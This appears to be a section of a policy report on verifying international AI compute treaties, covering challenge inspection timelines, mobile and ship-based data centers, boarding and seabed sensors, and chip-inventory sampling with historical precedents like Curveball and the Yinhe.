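The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for challenge inspections would be too slow for a mobile data center. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host can then keep them out of the site for another 108 hours, so they may not get in until five days after giving notice. The host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, which can be 24 hours after the notice. By then, a container that takes eight hours to disconnect could be gone, and a ship sailing at 12 knots could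 have traveled more than 500 km. Chemical inspectors can also look for residue after the weapons have gone, but chips leave behind only the fixed equipment that served them.

No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in more than 25 years, although several have accused others of violations. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but the procedure remains untested.

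The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections, which its Executive Council would have to approve. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is better suited to challenge inspections, because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

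### The cost of a false accusation

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons agents. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. UN inspectors looked for the factories and found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment, but nothing illegal. Their search couldn't rule out the factories, because someone might have moved them.

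The claim was part of the American case for the invasion that began the next month. American and allied forces later found two trailers, which the CIA presented as mobile biological weapons plants. In 2004, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen for weather balloons. Curveball later admitted that he had made up his story.

The United States and China, which would lead the draft treaty, had a similar dispute over a ship in 1993. The United States claimed that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with American advisers present. They found no such ingredients, but the United States refused to apologize.

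An accusation about mobile compute would be just as hard to disprove, since many businesses could have a generator, coolers and a container. The ship-sorting filter described earlier would wrongly flag about 208 ordinary ships. A verifier should therefore have at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as a thermal image and a missing shipment of chips, before making an accusation public.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would guard against action taken by mistake or on a pretext, but the requirement shouldn't apply to routine inspections, because a slow vote could give the owner time to move the hardware. The paper also suggests that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, which would give inspectors grounds to act even if the hardware was gone.

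### Registering sites and announcing moves

The register of floating data centers suggested earlier could also cover containerized ones. Scher and colleagues' draft nearly does this already, because it defines a cluster by its chips rather than its building. Chips count as a cluster if they are in one place, exchange more than 25 gigabits a second between servers, or are networked to perform workloads together. A ship, a capsule or a group of linked containers could qualify. The draft also requires each party to prevent violations within its "borders and jurisdictions", which should include ships under its flag.

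If data centers had to be registered, an unlisted one would be a violation in itself, like a launcher in the wrong place under START. The strongest objection is that cheaters won't register their sites, and a register does only help if verifiers find them.

The notice that owners give before a move could include the route, the destination and the chips on board. Neither the draft treaty's tracking of new chips nor the 2023 proposal for a minimum holding period is equivalent to START's rules for dispersals. Companies would object that the notices would tell thieves and saboteurs where to find valuable hardware. The inspectorate could keep the notices confidential, but they could still leak. Notices would also do little about an unregistered ship, because inspectors would have no expected location to compare with its actual one.

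### Consent to boarding and seabed sensors

Article 110 expressly allows boarding under powers that states grant by treaty. States could therefore agree in advance to let inspectors board their merchant ships, with a two-hour limit for objections, as in the Liberian agreement. No published AI proposal is known to include such a clause.

States would almost certainly exempt their warships from inspection, and a cheating state could then put its cluster on one. Parties could promise to keep large clusters off all ships immune from inspection, but they would need some way to check. Under START, inspectors visited submarine bases and counted the warheads on a missile they had chosen, while covers hid the warheads' design. A similar visit could be limited to the ship's power supply and spaces large enough for a cluster. START shows that rivals can accept limited access to very secret vessels,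 but its inspectors knew which submarines carried missiles. Asking to inspect any supply ship at any time would be a much larger demand.

A seabed search would also require consent. Under Article 19, a foreign ship that carries out survey work in the territorial sea is not in innocent passage, and Article 20 requires underwater vehicles to travel on the surface there. Among current proposals, Teague and colleagues' plan for reciprocal hosting of hydrophones comes closest to agreed seabed sensors.

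The main objection is still the risk to submarines, because even if the sensors reported only steady tones, the host would have to trust equipment made by a rival. There is some precedent for hosting sensors, since the organization set up to monitor the nuclear test ban has 11 stations that detect underwater explosions, and states share the data. But a network that could detect a seabed cluster would often have to be close to a rival's naval bases, while the test-ban stations can be farther away because the sound of an explosion can cross an ocean.

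### Counting chips without finding the site

A chip inventory would work the same way whether the missing hardware was in a warehouse, a ship or a capsule. Manufacturers would report the serial number of every AI chip, owners would declare where each one was, and inspectors would compare the two lists. The number of chips unaccounted for would show how much hidden computing was possible, even if inspectors didn't know where the chips were.

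The records would have to be very accurate. The table applies different error rates to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, treating each as one H100 for simplicity.

| Share of chips unaccounted for | Number of chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202,000 | 3.4 hours | 14 days |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 1.4 days | 143 days |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | 14 days | 3.9 years |
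| 0.005% | 1,010 | 29 days | 7.8 years |

Public records leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Cutting that share to 0.1% would rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s, but a smaller hidden cluster could still break the draft treaty's limit in less than two days.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips. By the formula used earlier for finding at least one of several sites, checking about 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing if 1% are, and checking 3,000 would if 0.1% are. Inspectors would have to verify each chip's identity electronically, because an owner could otherwise show them a dummy with a copied serial number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses security features in AI chips that could eventually make this possible, but predicts that they will remain vulnerable until research makes substantial progress.

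The strongest objection is that random checks of declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones, such as chips that smugglers moved before the agreement or that a state made on a secret production line. Inspectors at chip factories could reduce the risk of secret production, as inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant did for missiles. Finding the smuggled chips would require old sales records, informants and intelligence work.

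Current proposals develop chip tracking more fully than any of the other options, and Scher and colleagues' draft would also give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. With an accurate inventory, an innocent state accused of running a secret compute ship could show inspectors where its chips were, whereas Iraq couldn't prove that its alleged trucks didn't exist.
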